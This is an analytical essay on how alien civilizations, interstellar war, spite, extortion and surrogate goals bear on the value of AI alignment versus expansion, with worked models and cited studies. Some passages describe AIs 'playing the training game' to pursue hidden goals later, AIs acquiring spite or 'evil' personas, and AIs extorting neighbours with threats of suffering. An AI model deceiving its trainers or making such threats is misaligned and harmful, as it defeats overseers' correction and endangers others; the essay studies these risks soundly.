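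Riché speculatively guesses that other civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as one from Earth, with a 50% interval of 90% to 105% and an 80% interval of 25% to 200%. A narrow central range is hard to justify from ignorance alone. Being very unsure how much value each would produce does not make the two averages equal, and a modest chance that human values are unusually good or bad by one's own standards could make them very different.

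### What expansion and alignment are worth

Riché combines these estimates in a simple model. Let S be the probability that Earth produces an expanding civilization, and A|S the probability that this civilization is aligned, given that it exists. The scores are again 1 for an aligned civilization and 0 for an unaligned one, and C is the value of no expansion from Earth, which the previous section called O. The expected value is:

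U = S·(A|S) + (1 − S)·C

C is the expected value of an expanding civilization from Earth multiplied by the degree of neutrality. Riché multiplies 84% for saturation by a slightly conservative 90% for similarity and rounds the result to 75%.

S covers any civilization that starts from Earth, including one run by an AI that has killed everyone. Work that raises S without affecting alignment therefore has to prevent catastrophes that would end all intelligent life, such as a pandemic after which no technological species ever emerges again.

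In Riché's optimistic scenario, alignment succeeds with probability 0.5. Aligned civilizations always expand, and half of unaligned AIs do, so S is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and two thirds of expanding civilizations are aligned. At 75% neutrality, C is 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.5.

Raising S while keeping the aligned share at two thirds gains 0.67 per unit of probability but gives up C. The net gain is 0.67 if nobody else would use the space and 0.17 at 75% neutrality. Moving probability from unaligned to aligned expansion gains 1 per unit in both cases, because Earth's civilization takes the space either way. Per unit of probability, alignment is therefore worth 1.5 times as much as expansion if nobody else would use the space, and six times as much at 75% neutrality.

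These figures are based on the assumption that every percentage point is equally hard to gain. Riché also considers the more realistic assumption that probabilities become harder to change as they approach 0 or 1. If the space would otherwise stay empty, effort to raise the probability of alignment given expansion is then worth twice as much as the same effort to raise the probability of expansion. At 75% neutrality, it is worth eight times as much. Both ratios stay the same in Riché's pessimistic scenario, where alignment has a 1% chance of success.

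The wide interval for similarity matters more than this choice. If others produced a quarter as much value per unit of resources, neutrality would be 21%, and raising S would be worth 0.53. If they produced twice as much, neutrality would be 168%, C would be 1.12, and raising S would be worth −0.45. In that case, expansion from Earth would do harm on average even without wars, because it would take space from civilizations that would have produced more value with it.

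### An unaligned AI as a bad neighbour

When C is 0.5, an unaligned AI that expands makes the universe worse by 0.5, even though its own score is 0, because it takes space that others would have used. It causes this loss by arriving first, even if it never attacks anyone.

Riché calls releasing a misaligned AI "strongly negative" but treats the loss of Earth's civilization as a fairly small matter, even though humans lose control of the future in both cases. The reason is that humans and aliens at a similar stage both still have a chance of aligning their AI. With an AI that is already misaligned, that chance is gone, so its expected value is lower than that of a typical civilization.

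Riché's model leaves out war. The extension that follows is not Riché's. It gives an unaligned civilization a value of −m instead of 0, where m is the expected harm from its fights with its neighbours. The space it takes peacefully is already in C and must not be counted again. With C still at 0.5, the formula becomes:

U = S·[(A|S) − m·(1 − A|S)] + (1 − S)·C

The table shows what each unit of probability is worth when it moves between outcomes.

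| Change | m = 0 | m = 0.1 | m = 0.5 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From unaligned to aligned expansion | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| From no expansion to expansion, two thirds of it aligned | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.17 |
| From unaligned expansion to no expansion | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |

If Earth expands, alignment is worth 1 + m, so the prospect of war makes alignment more valuable, but it makes ensuring expansion alone less valuable. One third of the added civilizations are unaligned, which lowers the value of ensuring expansion from 0.17 to 0.17 - m/3, so doing so is harmful once m is above 0.5. If nobody else would have used the space, it would be harmful only if m exceeded 2.

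In the first worked example of the previous section, an unaligned civilization's expected loss was 0.1, well below either threshold. With the same 50% chance of contact and 20% chance of conflict, m reaches 0.5 only if each conflict does five times as much damage as the loss of an entire aligned future. If contact is almost certain, as it is under self-indication, damage of 2.5 times that loss is enough.

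The threshold of 0.5 also assumes that C stays fixed when m rises. If unaligned civilizations from elsewhere are just as warlike as ours, the civilizations that replace ours will do harm too, and C falls to 0.5 − m/4. Expansion from Earth then turns harmful only when m exceeds 2, the point at which a typical expanding civilization has no positive value, wherever it comes from. The threshold of 0.5 is right only if Earth's unaligned AI would add harm that its replacements would not.

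The extension also leaves out wars fought by aligned civilizations. If the expected loss from those wars is a, alignment given expansion is worth 1 + m − a, which is the earlier formula G + K with a baseline gap of 1.

### Objections to neutrality

In the written debate *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), Riché put the saturation and similarity hypotheses to the participants. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, found saturation plausible if other civilizations are within reach, but rejected similarity, arguing that people today can influence what future humans do but not what aliens do. If the best futures are far better than middling ones, that influence is worth a great deal.

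Riché replied that similarity is a claim about how much value each civilization is expected to produce, regardless of who can change that amount. The reply is correct, but John's point still affects what people should do. If people raised the aligned share of Earth's expanding civilizations from two thirds to 0.8, with C still at 0.5, the value of expansion would rise from 0.17 to 0.3. Ensuring that Earth's civilization expands is worth more if people also expect to improve that civilization, which is another reason to work on alignment first.

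MacAskill was more sympathetic, and had for some time seen the likely presence of other civilizations as one reason to favour work on the quality of the future over preventing total extinction. But MacAskill expected their presence to reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, and Riché agreed. In the optimistic scenario, the reduction is a factor of four.

MacAskill also doubted that anyone can fully accept mediocrity while believing that their own actions matter. If people on Earth can make their civilization's future clearly better or worse, it is arbitrary to assume that alien futures are worth exactly what ours is worth now. It would make more sense to compare our prospects with those of a randomly chosen civilization. Riché answered that the problem is small as long as our actions change the expected value by less than about 1%. But in the optimistic scenario,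 adding one percentage point to the aligned share changes the expected value by 1.5%. The assumption of similarity is therefore less safe the more someone can do about alignment, and it is weakest for those who might decide what the first superintelligent AI values.

A more basic weakness of the 84% estimate in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* is that it depends on evidential decision theory. Riché finds saturation "mostly incorrect" under purely causal decision theory. Without copies to multiply the stakes, the worlds that matter most are those in which Earth's civilization gets the most space, which happens when it is alone. No other civilization would then use that space if Earth's didn't, so ensuring that Earth expands would again be worth close to 0.67.

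Riché argues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should still act on the evidential one. If your choice settles what a million copies do, the stakes on the evidential view are a million times as large. Even a 1% credence in that view would then count for about 10,000 times as much as a 99% credence in the causal one. This argument requires a common scale for comparing stakes across the theories, and Riché concedes that this step is not fully rigorous. The argument would also have people act on a theory they consider almost certainly false, simply because it multiplies the stakes.

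Causal decision theorists can reach a similar figure by using self-indication. Finnveden's calculation used it to estimate how many civilizations there are, then weighted each world by the space ours would get. This gives the same weighting that the evidential total utilitarian uses, so someone who rejects evidential decision theory but accepts self-indication should also expect others to use most of what Earth leaves. Only someone who rejects both can treat the space as probably empty, and they should also expect contact, and therefore war, to be unlikely.

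## Would alignment make conflict less likely?

If we assume for now that a war does the same damage whichever kind of civilization fights it, the sign of the conflict term depends only on whether an aligned civilization is less likely to go to war than an unaligned one (c_A < c_M). Alignment can affect these probabilities only by changing something that causes war.

### Why capable agents fight

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask why intelligent agents would choose a fight that leaves all of them worse off than they could be. The sequence of posts it belongs to attributes conflict to private information, an inability to make credible commitments, miscoordination, and conflict-seeking preferences. The posts are mainly about AI systems on Earth, but the same causes could lead to conflict between civilizations.

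Private information can make war a reasonable gamble. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two civilizations dispute 100 galaxies and that a war would ruin 20 of them. One side has either a 60% or a 90% chance of winning, and only that side knows which. If its chance is 60%, it can expect 48 galaxies from a war and will accept an offer of 48. If its chance is 90%, it will accept no less than 72.

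Suppose two civilizations are dividing 100 galaxies. The stronger one will fight unless it is offered enough, and its rival doesn't know whether that means 72 galaxies or only 48, but thinks there is an 80% probability that 48 will do. Offering 72 guarantees peace and leaves the rival with 28. Offering 48 leaves the rival with 52 if the offer is accepted and an expected 8 if it leads to war. The low offer yields 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 8 = 43.2 galaxies on average, so the rival makes it and accepts a 20% risk of war. If the stronger side does need 72, it can't prevent the war by announcing its strength, because it would make the same announcement if it were bluffing.

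The rival's values affect this choice. If it values a galaxy held by the other side at a fraction w of one of its own, the low offer is worth 43.2 + 52.8w and the high offer 28 + 72w. The high offer is better if w exceeds about 0.79. An AI that wants only paperclips has a w of 0 for neighbours who make none. An aligned civilization might have a w close to 1 if it came to share Riché's view that other civilizations produce about as much value as Earth's. But if it cared about aliens only as much as most people care about distant strangers, it would probably take the same gamble as the paperclip maximizer.

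Alignment would do less to fix the lack of information itself. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects information failures to be especially likely between humans and AIs, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and partly because the two sides analyse information differently. Civilizations with separate origins could have the same problems, whether or not Earth's AI is aligned.

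A civilization may also attack because it cannot trust its rival to keep a promise. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning a war now but will have only a 10% chance once its rival has finished growing. It can expect 48 galaxies from a war now, and its rival can expect 32. If it waits, the rival can insist on 72 and leave it with at most 28. Both would do better to divide the region equally and keep to that division, but the rival will have a reason to demand more later, so there is little reason to trust its promise unless something binds it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the dangers of extreme political and religious movements, gives the 1939 war between Finland and the Soviet Union as an example, in which Finland could not trust the Soviet Union to stop at its first territorial demands.

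Advanced AI systems might overcome both problems by letting others inspect how they work. For example, an AI could send its neighbour a copy of itself to examine, though the neighbour would need some way to tell that the copy was genuine. Game theorists have proved that if agents can make their commitments and disclosures conditional on each other's, at least one equilibrium avoids wasteful conflict. (In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.) But Clifton and colleagues warn that competition may make it risky to adopt such technology early, and that some of the necessary computations may be too hard.

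It is unclear which kind of civilization would find this easier. People who had aligned an AI might have learned to read its goals, and could use the same methods to show those goals to a neighbour. But an AI with a simple, permanent goal may be easier to trust than a civilization that is still working out what it values and might change its mind about a treaty.

Miscoordination can cause a war even between agents able to bind themselves. If each side commits to accepting no less than 60 of the 100 galaxies before learning of the other's commitment, they will fight even though neither wanted to. There are several defensible ways to divide a region, such as equally, by military strength, or by who arrived first. Alignment would give Earth's civilization human standards of fairness. This would help if its neighbours had similar standards, but could do harm if they didn't and Earth's civilization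 refused to compromise.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that advanced civilizations may already share norms, either because their values converge or because they have learned to coordinate. An AI that insisted on human norms in every case might come into conflict with these civilizations. Bostrom recommends building AI to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects such norms and helps settle disputes between others.

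Bostrom also raises the possibility that nearly all alignment failures, on Earth and elsewhere, produce AIs misaligned in the same direction. Unaligned civilizations might then have little to fight about, but only if their shared goal is impersonal. Two AIs that both aim to maximize the number of paperclips can work together, but two that each aim to control as much matter as possible will compete. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply to Bostrom, objects that the assumptions about how advanced AIs and aliens think and what motivates them need better support. Such convergence is too speculative to justify a low estimate of either c_A or c_M.

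Of the causes of conflict, alignment could most directly affect conflict-seeking preferences. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) point out in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that a spiteful agent finds war less bad, because the other side suffers too, and victory more rewarding, because the other side ends up with less.

In the example with known odds of 60 to 40, the two sides would accept as little as 48 and 32 galaxies, which leaves 20 galaxies to bargain over. If each side values the other's loss half as much as an equal gain of its own, they demand at least 55 and 39 or so, which leaves fewer than 7. If each values the other's loss as much as its own gain, they demand 58 and 42, and no agreement is better than war for both. Removing the spite from just one side would again leave 10 galaxies to bargain over, so alignment could help prevent such a war even though it affects only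 Earth's side. Better information and firmer commitments would not help two sides this spiteful, because there is no agreement that both would prefer to war.

### Why intent alignment may not prevent a war

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last post in the sequence, argues that intent alignment is not enough to prevent these failures, even though many of them look like things a well-designed AI would avoid. The post deals with "unendorsed" conflict, which the humans in charge would not have approved on reflection when they deployed the AI. If they would have approved a war, the problem lies in their own motives.

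An intent-aligned AI starts a conflict that its overseers don't endorse only if two things go wrong. First, the AI lacks some ability needed for cooperation or misunderstands what its overseers want in a bargaining situation. Second, consulting the overseers fails to correct the mistake.

An AI might be unable to cooperate because its developers rushed it. Suppose they let it commit itself to answering every threat with force, since this deters attackers, and it then meets a rival that has made an incompatible commitment. The result is a war the developers didn't want. Their AI did what it thought they wanted, but it committed itself too early.

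An AI can misunderstand how bad its overseers would consider a particular war, or how they would want to reason about a bargaining problem that nobody has faced before. Human examples could mislead the AI on both points. Macé and colleagues note that human negotiators often make a "fixed-pie error", in which they overestimate the extent to which one side's gain must be the other's loss. An AI that learned from such negotiators might mistake the error for a preference and reject agreements that its overseers would have welcomed.

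As a safeguard, the AI could ask its overseers before it does anything irreversible, but a catastrophe might leave them unable to answer, or the AI's own advice might have unintentionally distorted their judgment. The overseers may also have committed themselves long before to a system that cannot solve these problems. Distance makes consultation even harder, since an AI at a border 1,000 light-years from its overseers would wait 2,000 years for a reply.

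This argument shows that c_A could be well above zero, but not that it is higher than c_M. An unaligned AI can also make rash commitments or be bad at cooperating. Unlike an unaligned AI, an intent-aligned AI has overseers, whom it could misunderstand but who could also stop it. Which effect matters more probably depends on how long a civilization has to think before it makes irreversible commitments.

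### How training might make an unaligned AI less spiteful

The same Center on Long-Term Risk post also argues that intent alignment is not necessary for reducing conflict. Developers might be unable to give an AI the goals they want but still be able to avoid teaching it to harm others. The post gives the example of two SmartVaults that train in a shared environment. A SmartVault is an AI that guards a vault, taken from an earlier thought experiment.

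Suppose the overseers repeatedly keep whichever of two systems scores higher. If one scores 7 and the other 8, the first can win by raising its own score to 9 or by reducing its rival's to 6. Sabotage works as well as improvement, so training may reinforce any motive that leads to sabotage, and the system may come to value harming its rival as an end in itself. If the overseers instead keep every system that scores at least 7, a system gains nothing by lowering its rival's score.

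The change removes this incentive whether or not either system reports honestly, and it doesn't require predicting what the systems will eventually want. The post compares this with human evolution. An observer could hardly have predicted exactly what humans would come to care about, but might have guessed from how they competed and cooperated that they would sometimes want to help or harm each other.

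The method has to work before the AI starts "playing the training game", which means behaving as its trainers want only so that it can later pursue its own goals. After that point, changing the rewards may change the AI's behavior in training without changing its goals. The motives it forms early must also carry over into its final goals. A system that has learned to dislike one particular rival is less dangerous than one that has learned to harm whoever it meets, so the method matters most if spite generalizes. Macé and colleagues are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in misaligned AIs, but they think some of the measures could be easy enough to be worth trying.

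If the method works, it reduces c_M and therefore the conflict term. In the first worked example, where c_A is 0.05 and c_M is 0.2, reducing c_M to 0.05 makes an unaligned future better by 0.075 and lowers the value of alignment from 1.075 to 1. This drop is no reason to avoid such work, because it occurs only because failed alignment has become less dangerous.

### Would human values make a civilization more peaceful?

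Most people hesitate to use violence because they feel empathy, dislike causing harm, and live under social norms that forbid it. Macé and colleagues observe that few humans want to seriously harm others unconditionally. Political institutions can add further restraint. There is strong evidence that democracies are much less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states are, although the reason is disputed. The evidence is less reassuring about relations between democracies and non-democracies, and an alien neighbour might not resemble a democracy.

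Vengefulness exists in every human society. Revenge may have evolved because it deters attackers, but people in economic games also punish partners they know they will never meet again. Hostility towards outsiders has contributed to genocides, and aliens would be more foreign than any human outsider.

The survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that some people's desire for retribution extends to eternal punishment. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist, chose "forever" as the right length of extreme punishment, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the share was 19–25%. The questions were abstract, many people answered inconsistently, and the analysis kept only 1,084 of 3,082 respondents, so the figures are poor predictors of behavior.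 Still, they make it hard to assume that human values include no wish to harm others for its own sake.

Moral conviction can also prevent compromise. Some people treat a holy place or a principle as sacred, so giving up any part of it feels like a betrayal. Jerusalem's Temple Mount is the holiest site in Judaism and also contains the Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest in Islam, and no division satisfies everyone who claims it. A civilization with strong moral views might likewise refuse to compromise over how a neighbour treats sentient beings. For example, it might reject an offer of 60 out of 100 galaxies if the neighbour planned to fill the other 40 with slaves.

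How much of this would remain in an aligned civilization depends on what humans would endorse on reflection. If reflection makes people less vengeful and more concerned for other beings, c_A will be lower than human history suggests. But the essay warns that fanatics may still endorse their values after careful reflection, and an opponent of slavery surely would. Some of the commitments most likely to survive reflection could justify a war.

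Caution might also leave an aligned civilization weaker when it met others, for example if it had expanded slowly to settle moral questions first. Weakness mostly affects how much a civilization gets in a bargain, because if both sides know who is stronger, the weaker one can accept less and avoid a war. The risk of war is greater if the weaker civilization is still catching up, because a neighbour that expects to lose its lead has a reason to attack early.

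A reputation for mildness could also lead rivals to make worse offers. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, since other agents may be unable to tell how spiteful an AI is or may have already made their commitments. And a civilization that accepts bad offers loses territory but does not have to fight.

### Would an unaligned AI be easier to bargain with?

An unaligned AI might have no grudges and no sacred places. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, half the galaxies are about half as good as all of them, so it can accept almost any division that gives it more than it could expect from a war. According to a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, people who want power but have no fanatical beliefs ("pure conquerors") would likewise be open in principle to trade and compromise. If unaligned AIs resemble them, c_M could be low.

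But an unaligned AI might not have goals that can be partly satisfied by dividing resources. An AI that valued only complete control of a region would get nothing from half of it. It could still agree to a lottery for the region instead of a war, as in the earlier example, but only if it could trust its rival to accept the result.

An AI may not be free of spite either. Macé and colleagues describe several ways an AI could acquire it. One is competition, as in the SmartVault example. Spite can also serve as a commitment device, because others give way to an agent that seems willing to suffer to hurt them. An AI may also learn spite from human behaviour or preferences, or acquire it when training generalizes in an unexpected way. The idea that AI has no human vices is therefore weakest for systems trained largely on human data.

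Language models provide a little evidence that an AI's unwanted traits can include malice as well as indifference. PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil* describes research from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which found that language models' personas can unexpectedly develop traits including "evil". But a chatbot's persona is very different from the settled goals of an AI that runs a civilization.

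Even if it isn't spiteful, an AI that gives no weight to its neighbour's survival has less reason to hold back when an attack looks useful. A simulation can help examine how much this restraint matters.

### A simulation of wary civilizations

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated pairs of rational civilizations. In a Hobbesian trap, each side may attack because it fears that the other will. Each simulated civilization has a technology level between 0 and 1 that rises along an S-shaped curve. A higher level lets it observe and attack over greater distances. Neither civilization can see the other's level exactly.

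At each step, one randomly chosen civilization can attack another, hide by making itself look less advanced, or do nothing. An attack destroys the target if the target is weaker and within reach. A civilization loses 1 point if it is destroyed. A "selfish" civilization loses nothing for attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one, which has some moral objection to destroying others, loses 0.1 points. Each civilization tries to maximize its expected score over time, giving less weight to later points.

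Some of the simulated civilizations assume that their opponent acts at random. Others reason one level further and assume that their opponent is rational but expects them to act at random. Kuusela and Roy then gave the weaker civilization a chance of overtaking the stronger one and calculated what the stronger would do.

| Stronger civilization | What it believes about the other | How often it attacks |
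|---|---|---|
| Selfish | The other is selfish | Always |
| Weakly universalist | The other acts at random | More often the surer it is of being overtaken |
| Weakly universalist | The other is rational and also weakly universalist | Never |
| Weakly universalist | The other is rational, with a 50% chance of being selfish | Up to about 23% of the time |

When a weakly universalist civilization knows that the other shares its values, it need not fear being overtaken, because the other would gain nothing by attacking. When it thought that the other might be selfish, it struck first in 14–23% of runs if it was most confident that it would be overtaken, and never if it thought this less likely than not. The margin of error is almost 25 percentage points, so the exact rate is very uncertain. The weaker side also hid more often, in roughly 30–50% of runs, compared with at most 8% when neither side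 doubted the other's intentions.

The moral cost of attacking is probably these civilizations' closest equivalent to alignment in the sense used here. If alignment gives a civilization a reason not to destroy others, the results suggest that c_A is lower than c_M. But if the human values it is aligned with cover only humans, it may behave like a selfish civilization.

Any such difference would be smaller than the gap between "always" and 23%, because conflict-proneness includes wars that the neighbour starts. Suppose the stronger side decides whether to attack, each side is equally likely to be stronger, selfish civilizations always attack, and well-meaning ones attack 20% of the time. If the neighbour is selfish, a selfish Earth civilization always ends up in a war, and a well-meaning one does so 60% of the time. If the neighbour is well-meaning but uncertain, a selfish Earth civilization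 ends up in a war 60% of the time, and a well-meaning one 20% of the time. Either way, the difference is 40 percentage points, half the 80-point difference in how often Earth would attack if it were stronger.

The simulation probably makes war look too likely. Its civilizations know where the other is but cannot communicate, so neither can offer a bargain or prove its intentions. Attacks also arrive instantly and never leave survivors. Kuusela and Roy cite a 2013 argument by Janne Korhonen that real civilizations would hesitate to attack because the target could grow stronger while the attack was on its way, survivors might retaliate, and others might notice and turn against the attacker. The simulation's rates are less useful than its qualitative finding that good intentions do not guarantee peace if a civilization cannot tell whether its neighbour shares them.

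### When the two probabilities would differ

Many causes of war would affect aligned and unaligned civilizations equally. Suppose 10% of contacts lead to war because the neighbour is aggressive or neither side can verify the other's promises. Suppose also that Earth's values and mistakes add 5 percentage points if its civilization is unaligned and 2 if it is aligned. Then c_M is 0.15 and c_A is 0.12. With a contact probability of 0.5 and damage of 1, the conflict term is 0.5 × (0.15 − 0.12) = 0.015, a fifth of its value in the first worked example. The shared 10% makes both futures worse but doesn't change the difference between them.

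The two probabilities are therefore nearly equal if neighbours start most wars, or if most wars result from communication problems that no set of values can solve. They are also nearly equal, and both low, if advanced civilizations can verify each other's promises and few of them are spiteful. Someone who finds the arguments evenly balanced should also set the expected conflict term near zero. If c_M is equally likely to be 0.15 higher or 0.15 lower than c_A, the expected difference is zero, although the actual difference is 0.15 in one direction or the other.

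For c_A to be clearly lower than c_M, human concern for others has to extend to aliens, or unaligned AIs have to acquire spite that alignment would have prevented. It would be clearly higher only if human vengefulness or uncompromising moral causes survived reflection while unaligned AIs stayed free of spite and willing to bargain. The second case seems somewhat less likely, because AIs that learn from human data could pick up human vices without the restraints that usually come with them. This is a reason to expect c_A to be a little lower than c_M, but it would not justify the fourfold difference in the first worked example.

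## Would a conflict do more harm if the civilization were aligned?

Alignment could increase the expected harm from conflict by making each war more damaging, even if it also made war slightly less likely. The damage, h, includes the losses to Earth's civilization and its opponent, and the suffering of any minds that either side creates for the war or during it.

Earth's own losses count for more if its civilization is aligned, because it has more of value to lose. Suppose an aligned civilization from Earth is worth 1, an unaligned one is worth 0, and the civilization it meets is worth 1. A war that ruins half of what each side has built then does damage of 1 if Earth's civilization is aligned and 0.5 if it is unaligned. If the probability of contact is 0.5 and 10% of contacts lead to war whether or not Earth's civilization is aligned, the conflict term is 0.5 × 0.1 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.025.

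This effect is small. The suffering that a war creates could do far more damage.

### How destructive would a war in space be?

In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Phil Torres argues that space colonies would find it very hard to avoid catastrophic wars. Settlers on different worlds would evolve, or redesign themselves, into species that barely understood one another. Each would arm itself in case the others attacked, and the others might see those weapons as preparation for an attack. Torres considers only colonies from Earth and assumes there are no spacefaring aliens, but most of the argument would apply to aliens too.

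On Earth, a state can stop this spiral by punishing aggressors. Between the stars, help would come too late, since even a signal to the fairly close star Gliese 581 takes 20 years. The threat of retaliation might not deter attackers either, because a victim might not know which of billions of civilizations had struck it, and defences have often lagged behind new weapons.

The astrobiologist Milan Cirkovic (2018) replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that wars between stars would rarely be worth fighting. An attacker would have to send its forces across light-years, while the defender could concentrate its own at home. A defender facing defeat could also destroy most of what the attacker had come for. Even if civilizations had settled 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions of undefended stars would remain, and they would be easier to take.

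Cirkovic also dismisses Torres's suggestion that future weapons could destroy whole galaxies. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if all their mass were converted to energy. It would also take tens or hundreds of millions of years, giving the enemy plenty of time to prepare. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) adds that isolation should make war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight about.

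These replies work better for scattered colonies than for expanding civilizations that meet at a border, where little unclaimed space may be left. Cirkovic makes an exception for a large technological gap, which could exist between Earth's descendants and aliens. Cirkovic also claims that aggression will fade once biological evolution no longer shapes minds. This claim is weaker because competing goals would remain, and Cirkovic expects an AI that maximized spaceships to quickly defeat one that maximized paperclips.

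The essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that weapons will eventually become too powerful for any defence. Its main example is vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a powerful enough device might start a bubble of the stable state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The essay gives a 50% chance that this is possible and a 75% chance that self-replicating machines could end a galactic civilization. Both figures are guesses, and Cirkovic considers the instability of space pure speculation.

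A weapon like this would greatly increase h with or without alignment, because most of the victims would be neighbours and bystanders. If each war destroyed Earth's civilization and ten others, each of the ten as valuable as an aligned one from Earth, h would be 11 with alignment and 10 without it. The conflict term would then depend mostly on which kind of civilization fought more often. If Cirkovic is right, physical destruction adds little to h in either case.

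### The argument from leverage

An enemy can hurt a civilization that cares about conscious beings without invading it. The enemy can create such beings on its own computers and threaten to make them suffer. Sotala and Gloor describe this form of extortion and warn that it could be used against an AI whose fallback goal was to reduce suffering. Other powerful AIs would then have a reason to create suffering in order to control that AI.

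Enemies could not gain leverage over a civilization that wants only inert objects by threatening sentient beings. They could threaten to destroy its paperclips, but they would have to get past its defences first, and the loss would not matter to anyone else. Alignment might therefore replace threats against worthless objects with threats against sentient beings.

The suffering occurs only if a threat fails and the threatener carries it out. Suppose an aligned civilization receives such a threat in 10% of contacts and refuses one in five, and the other side always carries out a refused threat. The suffering then occurs in 2% of contacts, which is a 1% chance overall if the probability of contact is 0.5. With a baseline gap of 1, these threats would cancel the whole value of alignment only if each one carried out did 100 times as much damage as losing an aligned future. The required damage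 would be lower if the baseline gap were smaller, and each threat would count for more on a suffering-focused view.

An unaligned AI from Earth might also make threats itself, to extort a neighbour that cares about suffering. Suppose for simplicity that indifferent civilizations always threaten those that care, and that no other pairing leads to such threats. If a share s of the neighbours care, an aligned Earth civilization faces a threat in a share 1 − s of its contacts, and an unaligned one makes a threat in a share s of them. Alignment then makes these threats more common only if fewer than half of the neighbours care about suffering.

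In Riché's optimistic scenario, two thirds of expanding civilizations from Earth are aligned. If two thirds of alien civilizations also cared about suffering, alignment on Earth would halve the frequency of such threats, from two thirds of contacts to one third. If alignment almost always failed elsewhere and left AIs indifferent to suffering, alignment on Earth would make the threats much more common. The leverage argument is therefore strongest if an aligned civilization from Earth would be a rare exception.

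### Refusing threats

A civilization could commit never to give in to threats, so that nobody would gain by making them. This works only if other civilizations respond to incentives and learn of the commitment before they bind themselves to carry out their threats. It would not deter an enemy that wants to cause suffering for its own sake.

Refusal also makes the remaining threats more likely to be carried out. In the example above, the other side made a threat in 10% of contacts and carried one out in 2% of contacts. If the civilization now refuses every threat, it is better off only if threats fall to below 2% of contacts.

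*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, by Baumann, describes another problem with a policy of refusing to give in to threats. The policy makes life harder for threateners, which may give them a reason to punish anyone who adopts it. They would direct the punishment at whatever the civilization really cares about. The civilization must also distinguish threats from hard bargaining over a mutually beneficial trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

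### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal redirects threats toward something harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published the first post about it a year later.

In Baumann's example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, as she might have before, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a harmless ball of metal rather than killing her.

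For this to work, Bob has to believe that Alice really cares about the sphere. Threatening to make it must also be about as easy and effective as threatening to kill her. If the sphere threat is less attractive to Bob, he will return to the original threat, and if it is more attractive, Alice will face more extortion. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that one side or the other usually won't know exactly how the two threats compare.

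The new goal must also be stable. Once Alice cares about preventing the sphere, she has a reason to hide that she does, or to adopt another surrogate for threats to target instead. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently thought of a similar scheme, rejected it for this reason. Baumann thinks an agent could solve the problem by committing to keep the modified goals. Advanced AIs might also prove their goals to each other through accurate simulations, although civilizations that had just met might not trust the data.

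Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether an AI can respond to the two kinds of threat in the same way. They gave language models the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. In 101 scenarios, they compared a model's reaction to an ordinary threat, such as a threat to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business, with its reaction to an equally costly threat to burn money.

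Simply instructing the model to adopt the goal worked much less well than training it on examples. A procedure with three separate prompts did about as well as training. In the first, the model checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. In the second, it translates any such threat into the ordinary threat it replaces. In the third, it makes a decision from a prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals. Keeping the prompts separate matters because a model might be less willing to give in if it knew the threat was harmless. The three-prompt procedure also had the fewest unwanted effects on the model's other behaviour.

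These results concern only the threatened agent. An enemy in another galaxy would still have to learn about the surrogate goal and believe it is real before changing its threats.

### Agreements that leave the contest unchanged

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are commitments that leave every side at least as well off, and sometimes better off, however the conflict would otherwise have gone. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates them with the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve and the worst outcome is that both dare. The table shows the first player's payoff, then the second's.

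| Choices | Original game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If each player expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who dares. The agreement avoids this problem by making the choices symbolic. Each player secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and both have promised in advance what they will do for each combination. If both write "dare", they crash with a probability of only 5/12, and otherwise both swerve.

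The other combinations rely on an extra option that lets the second player concede. Without the agreement, conceding gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so the second player would never choose it. Under the agreement, the first player shares the 8. For example, if the first player wrote "dare" and the second wrote "swerve", the first keeps 5 and gives the second 3.

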